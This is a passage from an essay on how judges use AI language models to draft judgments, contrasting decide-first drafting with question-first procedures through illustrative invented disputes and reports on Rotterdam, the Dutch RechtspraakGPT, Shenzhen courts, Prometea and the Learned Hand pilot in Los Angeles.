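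He could not confirm this. If he was right, the draft contained the correct test for a reason no judge could defend, and a judge comparing the draft with his own conclusion would have found nothing to correct.

For his second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for findings of fact. He listed the parties, the provision and the topics, and wrote that he "had to bake some judgments and assumptions" into the instruction. This time he got ten pages of specific and accurate examples, such as a group that had cancelled candidate forums. Part of the instruction asked for conclusions "showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech. That was a fair request from a judge who had already found that it had. But an undecided judge could send the same words and receive a one-sided collection of evidence, and nobody could tell from the instruction whether the judge had already decided.

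Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model would be much less likely to digress about dismissed parties. But even a better model has no access to the judge's reasons unless he provides them.

Christopher Patterson, the Florida chief judge who also says he decides first, told Wu that once you have a draft you can go back and add facts, case law or "findings that you want to make". He may mean findings he already had in mind. Taken literally, though, his remark means that he makes some findings only after he has decided the result and has a draft.

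### The Rotterdam experiment

In 2025 the Rotterdam District Court used AI to help structure and word the part of a criminal judgment that explains the sentence, according to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie. Criminal judges and a court lawyer examined the model's suggestions closely and changed them where necessary. The judges said that AI neither made nor prepared any decision, and they liked the speed and the clear structure. The court entered no privacy-sensitive information into the model.

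Advocatie does not report the case number, what the judges typed, how much of the model's text they kept or what the defendant was told. The case may be ECLI:NL:RBROT:2025:2077, which the same court issued on 18 February 2025, but this is unconfirmed, and that judgment's explanation of the sentence does not mention AI.

Rechtbank Rotterdam's judgment of 18 February 2025 shows what such an explanation contains, whether or not AI had any part in the judgment. The defendant and another man had tried to rob someone at a cash machine. The prosecutor asked for six months in prison and the court imposed 130 days. A reader could guess at several grounds for the shorter term. The court had held him not responsible for a separate threat because he was psychotic at the time. It had convicted him of attempted rather than completed robbery, and it found that a disorder and low-average intelligence reduced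 his responsibility. But the court also chose the length to give care organisations the opportunity to arrange for him to enter a clinic straight after prison.

A model given only "130 days" would probably have built an explanation from the obvious grounds and might well have left out the clinic. Nearly everything that explains this sentence is also medical or personal, the kind of information the Rotterdam judges kept out of their experiment. They were right to do so, but judges who withhold private details have to describe the defendant in general terms, or let the model explain a typical sentence and add the defendant's own details afterwards. The less information they give the model, the more of the explanation it has to invent. The Rotterdam judges concluded that public AI tools had limited use for this work, and they were considering a closed internal system.

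### The closed system the Dutch courts built

The Dutch judiciary introduced such a system in December 2025. RechtspraakGPT is an internal equivalent of ChatGPT, open to all court staff after a course of about fifteen minutes. It cannot search the internet or the courts' own databases. Under internal notices released with De Rechtspraak's AI strategy, *Verantwoord en innovatief* (2025), staff may use it to summarise policy documents and anonymised minutes, rewrite text in plain Dutch and compose short messages. They may not put case documents into it or use it to support judicial decision-making, so the Rotterdam judges could not use it to word a sentence.

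The main obstacle is European law. The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Such systems must meet demanding requirements, including on transparency and human oversight. Beekhof and de Kluiver, lawyers on the staff of a Dutch court, write in *AI en rechtspraak* (2026) that RechtspraakGPT does not yet meet these requirements and will probably need at least five more years to do so. In their reading, judges may use the tool to summarise published case law or to write plain-language passages unconnected with any particular case, but not to draft judgments.

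In its strategy of January 2025, the Dutch judiciary foresees a large role for AI in preparing draft judgments. But it is keeping AI out of all high-risk work until the courts can meet the legal requirements, and it rules out handing judicial decision-making to a machine, such as a robot judge. In May 2025, the manager of the AI programme said that staff often asked about using ChatGPT for a draft judgment, and that no responsible way to do so was in sight in the short term.

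A supporter of decide-first drafting might argue that putting a finished decision into words is not "applying the law to facts", so the high-risk rules should not cover it. This is plausible if the judge has supplied the reasons. But if the judge has supplied only the result, the model has to connect the law to the facts itself, which is the activity the Act describes.

### When the outcome is the judge's and the reasons are not

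The slide *Possible "AI" Use Cases*, from a 2024 webinar on court administration, describes a judge who has decided in favour of Alice and not Bob. It raises the question of whether AI might help her prepare the judgment, "perhaps" with the judge telling the model which key elements led to her decision. The word "perhaps" makes that step optional, but the view that AI may write the judgment once the judge has decided depends on it.

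Suppose the judge in Hale's case skips it and types, "Claimant wins, breach proved, £6,400." The judge does have reasons. The text message was about the guttering. The weather could not have extended Orme's time beyond 20 September, and the judge accepts Hale's evidence that the hay stayed dry until October. The model knows none of this, and writes:

> Rain on nineteen days in August is not exceptional. A competent roofer expects bad weather and plans for it. The contract therefore gave Mr Orme no extra time, and he must pay for all the damage that followed his failure to finish by 1 September.

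The judge signs the judgment because the order is the one the judge wanted and the paragraph reads sensibly. The paragraph doesn't contradict anything the judge believes, because the judge never formed a view on whether the weather was exceptional. The judgment now contains a finding that nobody made and omits the fact that decided the case, which was the date the hay got wet.

Orme reads the judgment and concludes that he lost because of the weather. He finds rainfall records showing the wettest August in forty years and pays for an appeal. If he wins the point, the appeal court may overturn a correct result or send the case back for a finding on when the hay got wet. He also has no reason to attack Hale's evidence about October, which may have been the weakest part of her case. If he loses, it may be because the appeal court respected the trial judge's assessment of the weather, although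 the trial judge never made one. Under *Morgan*, that respect depends on the official having considered the evidence.

The decision in a small claim like Hale's binds no later court. But if a higher court had signed the same paragraph, it would have set a precedent that nineteen wet days in August are not exceptional, even though the judges meant to leave that question open. Builders and their customers would then write and price their contracts accordingly. Later courts follow the ground of a decision, so a model that chooses the ground can change the law even when the judge has decided who wins.

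A model can also fill gaps in the file with facts that neither party stated. Beekhof and de Kluiver describe a dispute over a defective car that had been to a garage several times. A model analysing the file might state as established that the buyer complained to the seller in time, because buyers in such cases usually have. Dutch civil judges may not add facts of this kind. Beekhof and de Kluiver are discussing analysis, but the risk is probably greater in drafting, because a model told that the buyer wins may add whatever facts are needed to support that result.

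They also argue that if a judge's decision rests on an AI suggestion, nobody can examine or criticise the actual reasoning behind it. In Hale's case the reasoning is sound enough, but it has stayed in the judge's head. The losing party is no better off, because in both cases the text he has to argue against does not explain why he lost.

### How much the judge must supply

Supporters reply that the judge can give the model the reasons, or correct the draft if it gets them wrong. This is a good answer, but it means that choosing the winner is not enough. Supplying the reasons beforehand is also much safer than correcting them afterwards. Williams points out that a reader cannot find what an AI text has left out just by reading it, and has to redo the work. A judge who has already written down the reasons has done that work, and would notice at once that October was missing. Without that record,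 the judge can compare the draft only with memory, and may miss an omission because the draft is fluent and reaches the expected result.

The record can be short. In Hale's case it might read:

> "No rush" meant the guttering, which he was fitting when the text arrived. Any sensible roofer would have read it that way. I make no finding on the weather or the six days elsewhere. Even with nineteen extra days, his time ran out on 20 September. I believe Hale that the hay was dry until October, and her neighbour saw it. The amount is not disputed.

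A judge could dictate this in a minute. In it, the judge answers each disputed point on which the result depends, says what evidence was persuasive, and explains to Orme why his best argument failed. The judge also says what is not being decided. This is easy to forget, but nothing else here would stop a model from inventing a finding about the weather.

One way to test such a note is to imagine giving it to two drafters who cannot consult each other. If they might write judgments that Orme would appeal on different grounds, the note is not detailed enough. "Claimant wins, breach proved" fails because one drafter might rely on the weather and the other on the six days elsewhere. With the longer note, their judgments would differ only in style and arrangement. "Granted, no objection" is enough for an unopposed request for more time.

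Where the parties disagree about the law, the judge must also state in the note which rule applies. Otherwise the model will choose one, perhaps for a poor reason such as the number of briefs on each side. Rodriguez drafts with AI only in fields he knows well, which gives some protection against this, but less against mistakes about the facts. Thirty years of experience with building disputes would not help a judge check whether the model had correctly guessed why he believed Hale.

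This standard allows a judge to adopt a reason that the model suggested, as long as he is willing to rest the decision on it. A judge may find a better argument in a draft than his own, just as judges often take good arguments from barristers, and judges who sit together often sign reasons that none of them would have written alone. A judgment has to justify the decision, but it need not record how the judge reached it. If Orme proved that August was the wettest on record and the judge would still find against him for the same amount, then the weather was not a reason for the decision, and the judge should remove it from the judgment.

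A judge who meets the standard in a contested case will save less time than one might expect, because the note already contains most of the thinking. The model can still help a judge with no clerk by adding the history of the dispute, the contract terms and the undisputed law, and by putting everything in order. But New York's conditions do not require judges to record their reasons before they ask for a draft, and a judge with many rulings due will be tempted to type three words instead. This is a reason to use software that withholds the draft until the judge has answered set questions.

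## Requiring the judge to answer set questions before a draft is produced

Question-first drafting makes the judge's note compulsory. A judge who types "claimant wins" gets no draft. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every issue that could change the result.
2. Put each issue to the judge as a question.
3. Require an answer, a reason and a reference to the evidence.
4. Produce a draft that contains only those answers, the undisputed background and statements of law that the judge has approved.
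5. Trace each paragraph of the draft back to an answer, and query any paragraph that has none.

No court appears to use all five parts of the procedure. Some courts and companies use some of them, and a Louisiana judge has published a plan that comes close to the full procedure.

### An invoice for £18,400

In another invented dispute, Tarn sells eighty dining chairs at £230 each to Brook, who runs a hotel. The chairs arrive late and Brook never pays the £18,400. When Tarn sues, Brook replies that they were the wrong chairs and counterclaims £3,150, the cost of hiring chairs while she waited. The software puts four questions to the judge.

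| Question | Answer | Reason and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did Tarn supply the chairs Brook ordered? | Yes | They match the sample she approved (page 9). She used them for years and complained about the colour only after Tarn sued. |
| 2. Was the delivery late? | Yes, by three weeks | The contract says 1 February 2019 (page 6) and the delivery note says 22 February (page 14). |
| 3. What did the delay cost her? | £3,150 | Three weeks' hire at £1,050 a week (pages 22 to 24). |
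| 4. Could she reasonably have avoided that cost? | No | Tarn says she should have kept her old chairs. I accept that she had already sold them to make room (page 31). |

The judge deducts £3,150 from £18,400 and awards Tarn £15,250, leaving interest and costs for later. The model then writes the judgment and labels each paragraph with the answer it comes from. Suppose one paragraph reads, "An experienced hotelier would have checked on her order in January." The judge made no such finding, so the paragraph should have no label, and the judge deletes it. But the model could wrongly label a paragraph "answer 2" when it contains a statement the judge never made. The judge still has to compare each paragraph with the answer, but both are short.

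Every paragraph of the finished judgment now matches one of the judge's answers, but the award is still wrong. Brook, who has no lawyer, had ended her defence by writing, "In any case this is years out of date." Payment was due on 31 March 2019 and Tarn sued on 9 June 2025. In England a creditor normally has six years to sue on an ordinary contract, so Tarn was ten weeks late. The claim fails and Brook owes nothing, unless she had acknowledged the debt in writing or paid part of it in the meantime, which would have restarted the six years.

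The list left this out because neither side mentioned it in its witness statement. The judge typed "1 February 2019" without noticing how old the claim was, since question 2 concerned only the gap between two dates in the same month. Tracing can catch a finding that the model added to the judge's answers, but it cannot show that a question was missing from the list.

### Schlegel's locked stages

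Scott Schlegel, the Louisiana appeal judge who would keep AI out of decision-making, has written the most detailed plan for holding back the draft. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025) sets out a ten-phase routine that a judge can follow with an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot does not enforce the routine, so Schlegel's *The Order of Work* proposes software for a whole court that would keep its tools locked until people have completed their part of the work.

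| Tools | What they do | What unlocks them |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | Check deadlines, page limits and procedural rules, and link each citation to its source | Nothing; they run on every filing |
| Organising tools | Produce timelines, summaries, a list of the alleged errors and a bench memorandum without conclusions | A law clerk or central staff member confirms having considered the pleadings and completed a first analysis |
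| Drafting tools | Put the decision into words in the judge's usual style | The judge, who has also reviewed the record, discusses the case with staff, sets a direction, explains the reasoning and decides whether AI should help |
| Consistency check | Searches the court's earlier decisions for conflicts | A draft exists |

Drafting therefore begins only after the judge has explained which way the case should go and why, but Schlegel does not specify what anyone must write down at that point. If the system required only a click, drafting could begin whether the judge had given a full explanation or just said "affirm." The clerk's confirmation has the same weakness, and it resembles the recital of "careful consideration" that the Supreme Court declined to treat as conclusive in *Morgan*.

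The earlier ten-phase guide comes closer to a question-and-answer format. In phase one the judge works without generative AI, reading the briefs and the record, identifying the assignments of error (the appellant's specific complaints about the lower court's ruling), doing some research and settling the direction of the review. The AI then prepares a neutral memorandum, and the judge tests the AI's accuracy on the case and records its mistakes. The AI does not start drafting until phase five, "once a position is set". The sample instruction for that phase tells the AI to grant or deny the request "for the following reasons" and leaves a blank for the judge to fill in.

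Another sample instruction tells the AI to check whether the draft covers every assignment of error, list any that are missing and ask the judge how to address each one. These questions come after the first draft. A court could get much of the benefit of question-first drafting by having the AI ask the judge how to address each assignment of error before it writes the draft.

In *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, Schlegel justifies this caution by arguing that judges "are not editors of machine output" and that AI should not supply the reasoning. He suggests starting with limited matters, such as rulings made while a case is ongoing, because he considers current tools unready for complex appeals and long records. He presents the guide as one judge's evolving approach, not as a tested method.

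### The memo that missed the point

Schlegel's *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment* also gives a good example of a missing question. Schlegel gave a new application to a legal AI tool connected to real case law. He instructed it to verify the parties' authorities, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline before writing a neutral bench memorandum that did not recommend a result. The tool did all of this. Schlegel saw no obvious hallucinations and thought the memo looked very much like the work of a serious research attorney.

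Then his law clerk walked in and said, "Judge, I think this matter is moot." A case is moot when a decision can no longer make any practical difference, for instance because a tenant fighting an eviction has already moved away. She was right, so the court did not need the careful analysis in the memo.

Schlegel says he could add a step to check for mootness, and maybe he will, but he thinks it would help only the next time mootness is the problem. His clerk noticed the issue without being told to look for it, whereas he had designed the tool to stay within its instructions. His ten-phase guide does tell the AI to verify jurisdictional requirements, but in phase seven, after it has drafted. A question-first system should start with jurisdictional questions, because one answer may make the rest unnecessary.

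This single case does not show how often clerks miss such points. A current model might well have noticed the problem if Schlegel had asked it for any reason not to decide the case. The case is still a warning about fixed lists of questions, because a judge who works through one also stays within instructions. Without that clerk, a judge could have reasoned well on every question without noticing that the dispute was already over.

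### Systems that already ask questions

LexisNexis, the legal publisher, sells judges a drafting tool. According to Above the Law (2025), the judge uploads the case files and the tool lists the key facts and legal issues. The judge reviews the list and can add to or edit it, and the tool then writes a full draft opinion in minutes. As described, the judge does not have to resolve the issues before the tool writes the draft. In Brook's case, the judge could approve the heading "whether the hotel could have avoided the cost" and leave the tool to decide whether it could. This is draft-first use with the headings agreed beforehand, though reviewing the list would give the judge a chance to notice that the age of the claim was missing.

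Prometea, a system that the public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires developed with a university laboratory, prompts its user only for clerical details. AmCham Chile's *This AI Startup Generates Legal Papers Without Lawyers, and Suggests a Ruling* (2018) describes a demonstration in which a user told his phone that he wanted to create a ruling and gave the file number when prompted. Seconds later he had a draft ruling in a public housing case. According to the same report, prosecutors write the decisions, and the judge either approves each one or rejects it and writes another.

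The outcome in such a draft comes from older cases. According to *PROMETEA* (Corvalán, 2020), the system looks up the earlier rulings in a case, finds similar past cases, and proposes the solution they received. Corvalán, a deputy attorney general who co-directs the laboratory, reports a 96% success rate, with a human check afterwards. His small test on traffic accidents shows why such a rate can mislead. Two of the eighteen files were not traffic cases, and the system correctly referred them to a human. It got fifteen of the other sixteen right, but the answer in all fifteen was that nothing had broken the causal link between the accident and the damage, so a program that always gave that answer would have done at least as well on those sixteen.

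The Blavatnik School of Government reports that Prometea automates about half of the office's ordinary workload. But Prometea proposes a result before anyone has made a finding, which reverses the order of question-first drafting. *A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court* (Wei, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese design that likewise combined automatic question generation with a prediction of the judgment.

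The courts of Shenzhen come closer to asking the judge for findings. Their AI system, launched across civil and commercial cases in June 2024, now helps with filing, reading the file, hearings and drafting. A briefing for Hong Kong legislators, 立法會秘書處's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), says the system cross-checks the material, prompts the judge to rule on doubtful points, then drafts the judgment from the result the judge has chosen and keeps a record of the process. In Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, senior judge Fu Luqi gave an example in which the system flagged inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions at the hearing.

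Accounts differ on how much the judge has to supply. According to a September white paper on the system, reported in 吴 (2026), *从辅助办案到数智原生*, the judge must find the facts, apply the law and reach the result, and the system may not replace this work with conclusions generated at one click. The system also logs the points at which the judge decides. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges supplied less. They made an initial decision, the model generated reasoning to fit it, and the judges revised that reasoning. The courts may have tightened the process since then, or the white paper may state the rule while Liu and Li describe what judges do in practice.

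None of these accounts mentions a system that withholds the draft until the judge has given a reason on every issue, so Shenzhen seems to have decide-first drafting with some useful prompts. Its rules make judges responsible for their judgments, but a judge can bear responsibility for reasons that a model invented. 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) reports the principle that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility, and AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) describes guidelines from April that forbid the use of AI to issue rulings.

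By the end of August 2026 the system had helped to draft 678,000 documents, according to 吴. The white paper also reports that the appeal rate fell by 48% and the rate at which higher courts changed decisions or sent them back by 65%, which it attributes partly to changes in management and specialisation. These figures are evidence against the fear that faster judgments would lead to many more successful appeals, but they come from the courts' side and cannot show whether the reasons came from the judge or the model.

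### Special verdicts and lists of issues

Courts made people answer questions one at a time long before they had AI. An American federal judge can ask a jury for a special verdict, in which the jurors give a written finding on each disputed fact and the judge uses those findings to decide who wins. Question-first drafting demands more than a special verdict because the judge must also give reasons.

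Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, on special verdicts, deals with the problem in Brook's case. If the list of questions omits an issue of fact, a party who wants the jury to decide it must say so before the jury retires. Otherwise the judge may decide it. If the judge does not, the law presumes a finding that fits the judgment. A court applying this rule to Brook's case would presume that Tarn sued in time, although nobody had considered the dates. The rule spares the courts a second trial, but it would be a poor rule for software meant to keep out findings that nobody made.

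Employment tribunals in England and Wales offer a better model. They commonly work from a list of issues, drawn up before the main hearing and often agreed between the parties. In *Parekh v Brent* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal need not stick to an agreed list if the list would stop it deciding the case according to the law and the evidence. In *Mervyn v BW Controls* (2020) the court added that, where a party has no lawyer, it is good practice for the tribunal to consider at the start of the main hearing whether the list reflects the real dispute. A judge who did this in Brook's case would have gone back to her defence and probably found the line about the claim being out of date.

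### Who writes the questions

Whoever writes the questions can influence the answers. "Did the chairs match the order?" is a fair question, but adding "given that Brook used them for years" pushes the judge towards yes. Brook's case shows that leaving a question out can be worse than slanting one. In 1963 Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas of the U.S. Supreme Court objected to Rule 49 partly for similar reasons, arguing that it weakened juries and gave judges more power to decide cases as they saw fit.

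A defender of question-first drafting can fairly reply that somebody always frames the case, whether lawyers in their pleadings or clerks in their bench memoranda. A written list at least lets the parties see the framing and object to it, provided the court shows it to them before the hearing. Brook might not know the word "limitation", but she could say that the list ignores her point that the claim is too old.

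AI can reasonably propose the questions. Thomson Reuters' *The judge's guide to AI adoption without compromising authority* quotes a "bright line test" from Judge Thumma, under which a judge should not let AI do anything that a clerk could not do, and clerks routinely list issues. The judge then needs to compare the proposed questions with the original claim and defence. An AI summary would be much less useful for this, since a model that missed Brook's last sentence when generating the questions could miss it in the summary too.

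Courts could also write standard lists of questions for common types of case. A list for debt claims would include the time limit, and the judge would add questions about the particular dispute. A mistake in a standard list affects every case that uses it, so courts should publish their lists and revise them when appeals reveal a gap. Every list should end with the questions of whether anything else in the papers could change the result and whether there is any reason not to decide the case at all. Busy judges may get into the habit of answering no, but someone like Schlegel's clerk could use these questions to raise what she noticed.

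### How far to divide a case

A sensible rule is to ask the judge about each point that the parties dispute and that could change the order. If the system asked only "How much does she owe?" in Brook's case, the model would have to supply nearly all the reasons. Forty questions would make the judge rule on matters such as who unloaded the van, and every unnecessary finding gives the loser something else to attack on appeal.

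Even then, the way the questions divide the case can change the result. Suppose Brook has to prove both that Tarn agreed to deliver by 1 February and that the delay was her reason for hiring chairs. The judge thinks each is 60% likely and independent of the other. If each has its own question, the judge answers yes twice and Brook gets her £3,150. If one question covers both, the judge might answer no, because the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Whoever writes the list needs to know that English law supports separate questions here, because a court that finds a fact more likely than not treats it as certain.

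A panel of judges faces a different difficulty. For example, three judges might hear an appeal that Tarn can win only if the chairs matched the order and the claim was brought in time.

| Judge | Did the chairs match? | Was the claim in time? | Should Tarn win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If software combined the majority answer to each question, it would write a judgment for Tarn, although two of the three judges think he should lose. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. A court with several judges must therefore decide whether it is voting on the issues or on the result before the software produces a draft. Schlegel sits on an appeal court, but his plan refers to a single judge and does not address this problem.

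Some critics will object that judges do not think in lists. Linna and Linna say they use the issue-by-issue scheme of IRAC only to present legal reasoning, not to depict how judges decide. A judge might believe Brook about selling her old chairs partly because she was frank about something else. The software can allow for this and still require the judge's answers, by letting the judge answer in any order, link one answer to another and change any of them before drafting starts.

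Questions about honesty should be worded to produce a finding that the judgment needs. The system should ask "Whose account of the sale do you accept, and why?" rather than "Is Brook a credible witness?", which invites a verdict on her character. It should not suggest an answer or give a credibility score. Butler (2025), in *Augmenting justice*, summarises Schlegel's view that credibility, proportionality and equitable discretion must remain with human beings, and that courts must also put the right human at each decision point. A clerk who did not hear Brook give evidence should not answer these questions for the judge who did.

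Discretionary decisions are the hardest to divide into set questions. No series of yes-or-no answers can produce a prison sentence or settle where a child should live. The software could instead ask what the judge has decided, which considerations mattered most and why they outweighed the others. Even then, a standard sentencing form might have no suitable box for some reasons. The Rotterdam court, for example, chose 130 days partly so that the defendant could go straight from prison to a clinic. A judge whose reasons don't fit the form should be able to ignore it and write that part of the judgment unaided.

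### What counts as an answer

Requiring the judge to give reasons prevents the draft from relying on a model-generated explanation of why Brook lost on question 1. It also partly meets the stricter view held by some judges. *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (Kralik, 2026), written by a retired judge, argues that judges must reason through and write the essential parts of their decisions themselves. Ticking four boxes does not meet that standard, but a judge who gives full answers has written those parts if the draft keeps the judge's sentences unchanged.

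Answering the questions could become box-ticking. Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day, up 249 from the year before, according to Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. A judge with that caseload could routinely type answers like "I prefer the claimant's evidence, page 14". Software can check that page 14 exists, and perhaps that it concerns a delivery, but not that the judge has read it or thought about it.

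There is no complete reply to this, but compulsory reasons make abdication more awkward, because the judge must invent a specific reason for each issue instead of approving a fluent document as a whole. They also leave a record, and a court that found the same sentence in two hundred of a judge's cases would have grounds to ask about it. Courts can reduce the temptation by requiring answers only on disputed issues.

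The judge should also answer before seeing any answer from the machine, since a suggested answer may anchor the judge's thinking. But answering first may strengthen the judge's existing view. Liu and Li argue that a model that builds reasons around a judge's decision can reinforce what the judge already believed, and so amplify errors and biases. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

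One remedy is to have the model generate counterarguments to each answer after the judge has recorded it and before drafting begins. In Brook's case, it might raise the question of why she sold her old chairs before the new ones had arrived. Schlegel similarly recommends that the judge ask for the strongest argument supporting the lower court's ruling and then for the best counterargument, though his purpose is to test how well the AI understands the case.

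### When the draft exposes a mistake

Suppose the draft of Brook's judgment sets out the hire receipts in order, and the judge sees that the first covers the last week of January. The chairs were not due until 1 February, so the delay cannot have caused that week's cost. Her loss is therefore £2,100, and the award should be £16,300.

Reopening question 3 is safer than correcting the figures directly in the draft, because other paragraphs may rely on the old answer and the record would no longer match the judgment. The judge changes the answer and gives the new reason, and the software redrafts everything that depended on the old one. If the new answer contradicts another, the judge needs to resolve the conflict before getting a new draft. American judges can do something comparable when a jury's written answers conflict with its overall verdict, by sending the jurors back to think again.

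Changing an answer will not correct every mistake. If the judge notices only at this stage that Tarn sued too late, Tarn must have a chance to respond, because he may have a letter in which Brook admitted the debt. The software should therefore let the judge add a question, stop the drafting and invite the parties to comment.

A court should keep the judge's earlier answers, since they may show that the judge repeatedly changed the reasons but kept the same result. The judge may have been looking for reasons that would survive an appeal, or may equally have been finding better ones. Justice Kennedy's change of mind in *Lee v. Weisman* would have left inconsistent answers in such a record. Judges will stop changing their answers if courts treat every change as suspicious.

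Reopening questions in this way also shows that a draft can help a judge decide. Supporters of draft-first use go further and see no harm in starting with the draft if the judge reviews it properly.

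## The view that AI may draft first if the judge reviews the draft

A model given all of Brook's papers before anyone had listed the issues might well have drafted a judgment dismissing Tarn's claim as too old. A draft based on the whole file may therefore address an issue that a list of questions leaves out.

Supporters of draft-first use still want judges to decide cases. They argue that a judgment belongs to the judge who has considered it properly and adopted it, whoever or whatever wrote the text. Appeal judges routinely do something similar when they start from the trial judge's complete reasons, test them against the record and often adopt most of them, and nobody thinks they have failed to decide the appeal. If that is right, the order in which a judge reads the evidence and the draft should not matter, provided the judge reads both and could defend every paragraph.

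But an appeal judge also hears from a lawyer whose job is to attack the trial judge's reasons. A judge reviewing an AI draft has no such help unless the court shows the draft to the parties.

### Caseloads and the case for a first draft

The practical argument for this view is that AI drafting would save judges time. When Learned Hand, a start-up that builds AI for judges, announced its partnership with the Los Angeles County Superior Court in March 2026, it said the court had nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year, or roughly 2,000 cases per officer. Many of these need little of a judge's time, but the contested ones have to wait. Judge Karin Schwartz wrote in *The agentic referee* (2026) that the first free date for a motion in the California civil department she ran until recently was more than four months away.

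Jeffrey Ehrlich, an appeals lawyer in the same state, gives the fullest argument for AI first drafts in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026). He thinks a fair judge must get the law and facts right, follow the law even when the result is unwelcome, have no stake in the case, control personal sympathies and work reasonably fast. The sixth requirement is a conscience, meaning the ability to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way around it. Ehrlich rates AI as at least as good as human judges on the first five but says it has no conscience.

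He would therefore use AI where settled law gives an answer and rely on human judges where values conflict. Whether Tarn sued in time is a question that settled law can answer. Ehrlich excludes trials in which the judge must decide whom to believe, so his argument does not extend to what Hale meant by "no rush". He also admits that AI drafts are accurate enough only if somebody checks them, and that a judge too busy to write a ruling may be too busy to check one.

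In *Keep humans on the bench*, the retired Los Angeles judge John Kralik (2026) would instead address the caseload problem by appointing at least 100 more judges. Courts cannot make these appointments themselves, and judges with full calendars must still get through their cases in the meantime. The shortage explains why courts want machine drafts, but it does not show that reviewing a draft amounts to judging.

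The best evidence that AI can speed up courts comes from an experiment in Pakistan that Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash report in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The researchers could count resolved cases only by district, so they inferred the effect by comparing districts with more and fewer of these judges.

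These results support AI assistance in general more than draft-first use. The judges mostly asked JudgeGPT for legal research and help with writing. The specific training moved them towards improving and summarising text and away from generating whole documents, and the extra cases were associated with the combination of the tool and this training.

### Learned Hand in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles court began its pilot in February 2026 by giving Learned Hand's software to half a dozen civil judges, about 1% of its bench. The contract costs a little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The software uses language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

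A judge uploads the papers for a motion, a request for a ruling during a case, such as one to end it without a trial. The software organises the record, researches the law, analyses the arguments, checks citations and links its output to the case file. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, also says it flags places where lawyers bend the truth, according to LawNext's *Why Courts Are the Next Frontier for Legal AI* (2026). The software can then draft a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that some American courts publish before a hearing so that the parties can respond.

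In another Californian court, Santa Clara County Superior Court, a tentative ruling becomes the order without a hearing unless a party contests it (*Civil & Probate Tentative Rulings*). If a court with such a rule used AI to draft a tentative ruling and neither side contested it, the judge's review would be the only human consideration the ruling received.

The Los Angeles court requires judges to "review and edit the draft" before adopting it. Officials also said AI-assisted orders would undergo an independent review before publication, though the Los Angeles Times does not report who would do this review or what the reviewer would look for. A second reader could catch a false citation but would have trouble telling whether the judge had thought about the case.

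The software can use samples of a judge's writing to imitate his or her style. This saves editing but may make review harder. A judge reading a clerk's draft often stops at a phrase he or she would never use and asks what the clerk meant. A draft that sounds like the judge's own work gives fewer reasons to stop.

Klapper says a process called "Deep Verify" checks that the facts in every sentence of a draft match the cited authorities, and that judges can follow the links to check this themselves. If it works as he describes, it would be valuable against hallucinations. It would not help a judge choose between the two machine-written paragraphs in Hale's case, because every sentence in both could carry a correct link.

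### What the pilot has produced so far

Court officials have given conflicting accounts of how judges use the software. In March, the court's chief executive, David Slayton, said in Learned Hand's announcement that the court was exploring it only for administrative or research support. He later told reporters that six judges and their research attorneys were using it mainly for research, summaries and help drafting tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a republished CalMatters investigation. A court spokesperson then said that the court was testing it only on motions already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases. In June, the court's senior civil judge, Lawrence Riff, denied that judges were using generative AI to draft orders, according to the Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?*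 (2026).

These statements may all be accurate, because a draft ruling on an old motion never becomes an order, and people in the same pilot may use the tool differently. But there is no public confirmation that any litigant in Los Angeles has received a ruling that began as a Learned Hand draft.

Old motions are a sensible place to start testing, because the court can compare each AI draft with the judge's actual ruling without risk to anyone. But such a test cannot show how judges behave when they see a draft before forming a view, as they would in draft-first use.

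Neighbouring Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement with the company. Seven of its civil and probate attorneys use the tool, mainly for research memos, and its chief executive told the reporters that they do not use it to draft tentative rulings.

The Michigan Supreme Court has used Learned Hand since the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases, a court spokesman confirmed to the Los Angeles Times. Learned Hand (2025) said that people in an earlier pilot at the court had compared the product's output with the court's past work, but it gave no figures. The company also claims that the product draws only on verified legal authorities and has "extremely robust safeguards" against hallucinations.

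Learned Hand says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had published no results by May 2026, and neither court appears to have published any since. The Los Angeles court reviews the tool every quarter against what it expects of law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing, but it has not said how it measures any of these.

The contract also extends well beyond routine civil motions, to motions to exclude evidence from a criminal trial and requests by convicted people to reopen their cases. According to a judge who attended a lunch in March, two senior colleagues said there that the tool could generate tentative decisions on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Klapper and Slayton denied any such plan, though a spokesperson confirmed that the contract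 permits it. Ehrlich's argument gives little support to having AI draft these decisions first, because deciding whether a prosecutor's words carried a racial meaning is very different from applying a settled rule to agreed facts.

### Simulated judgments

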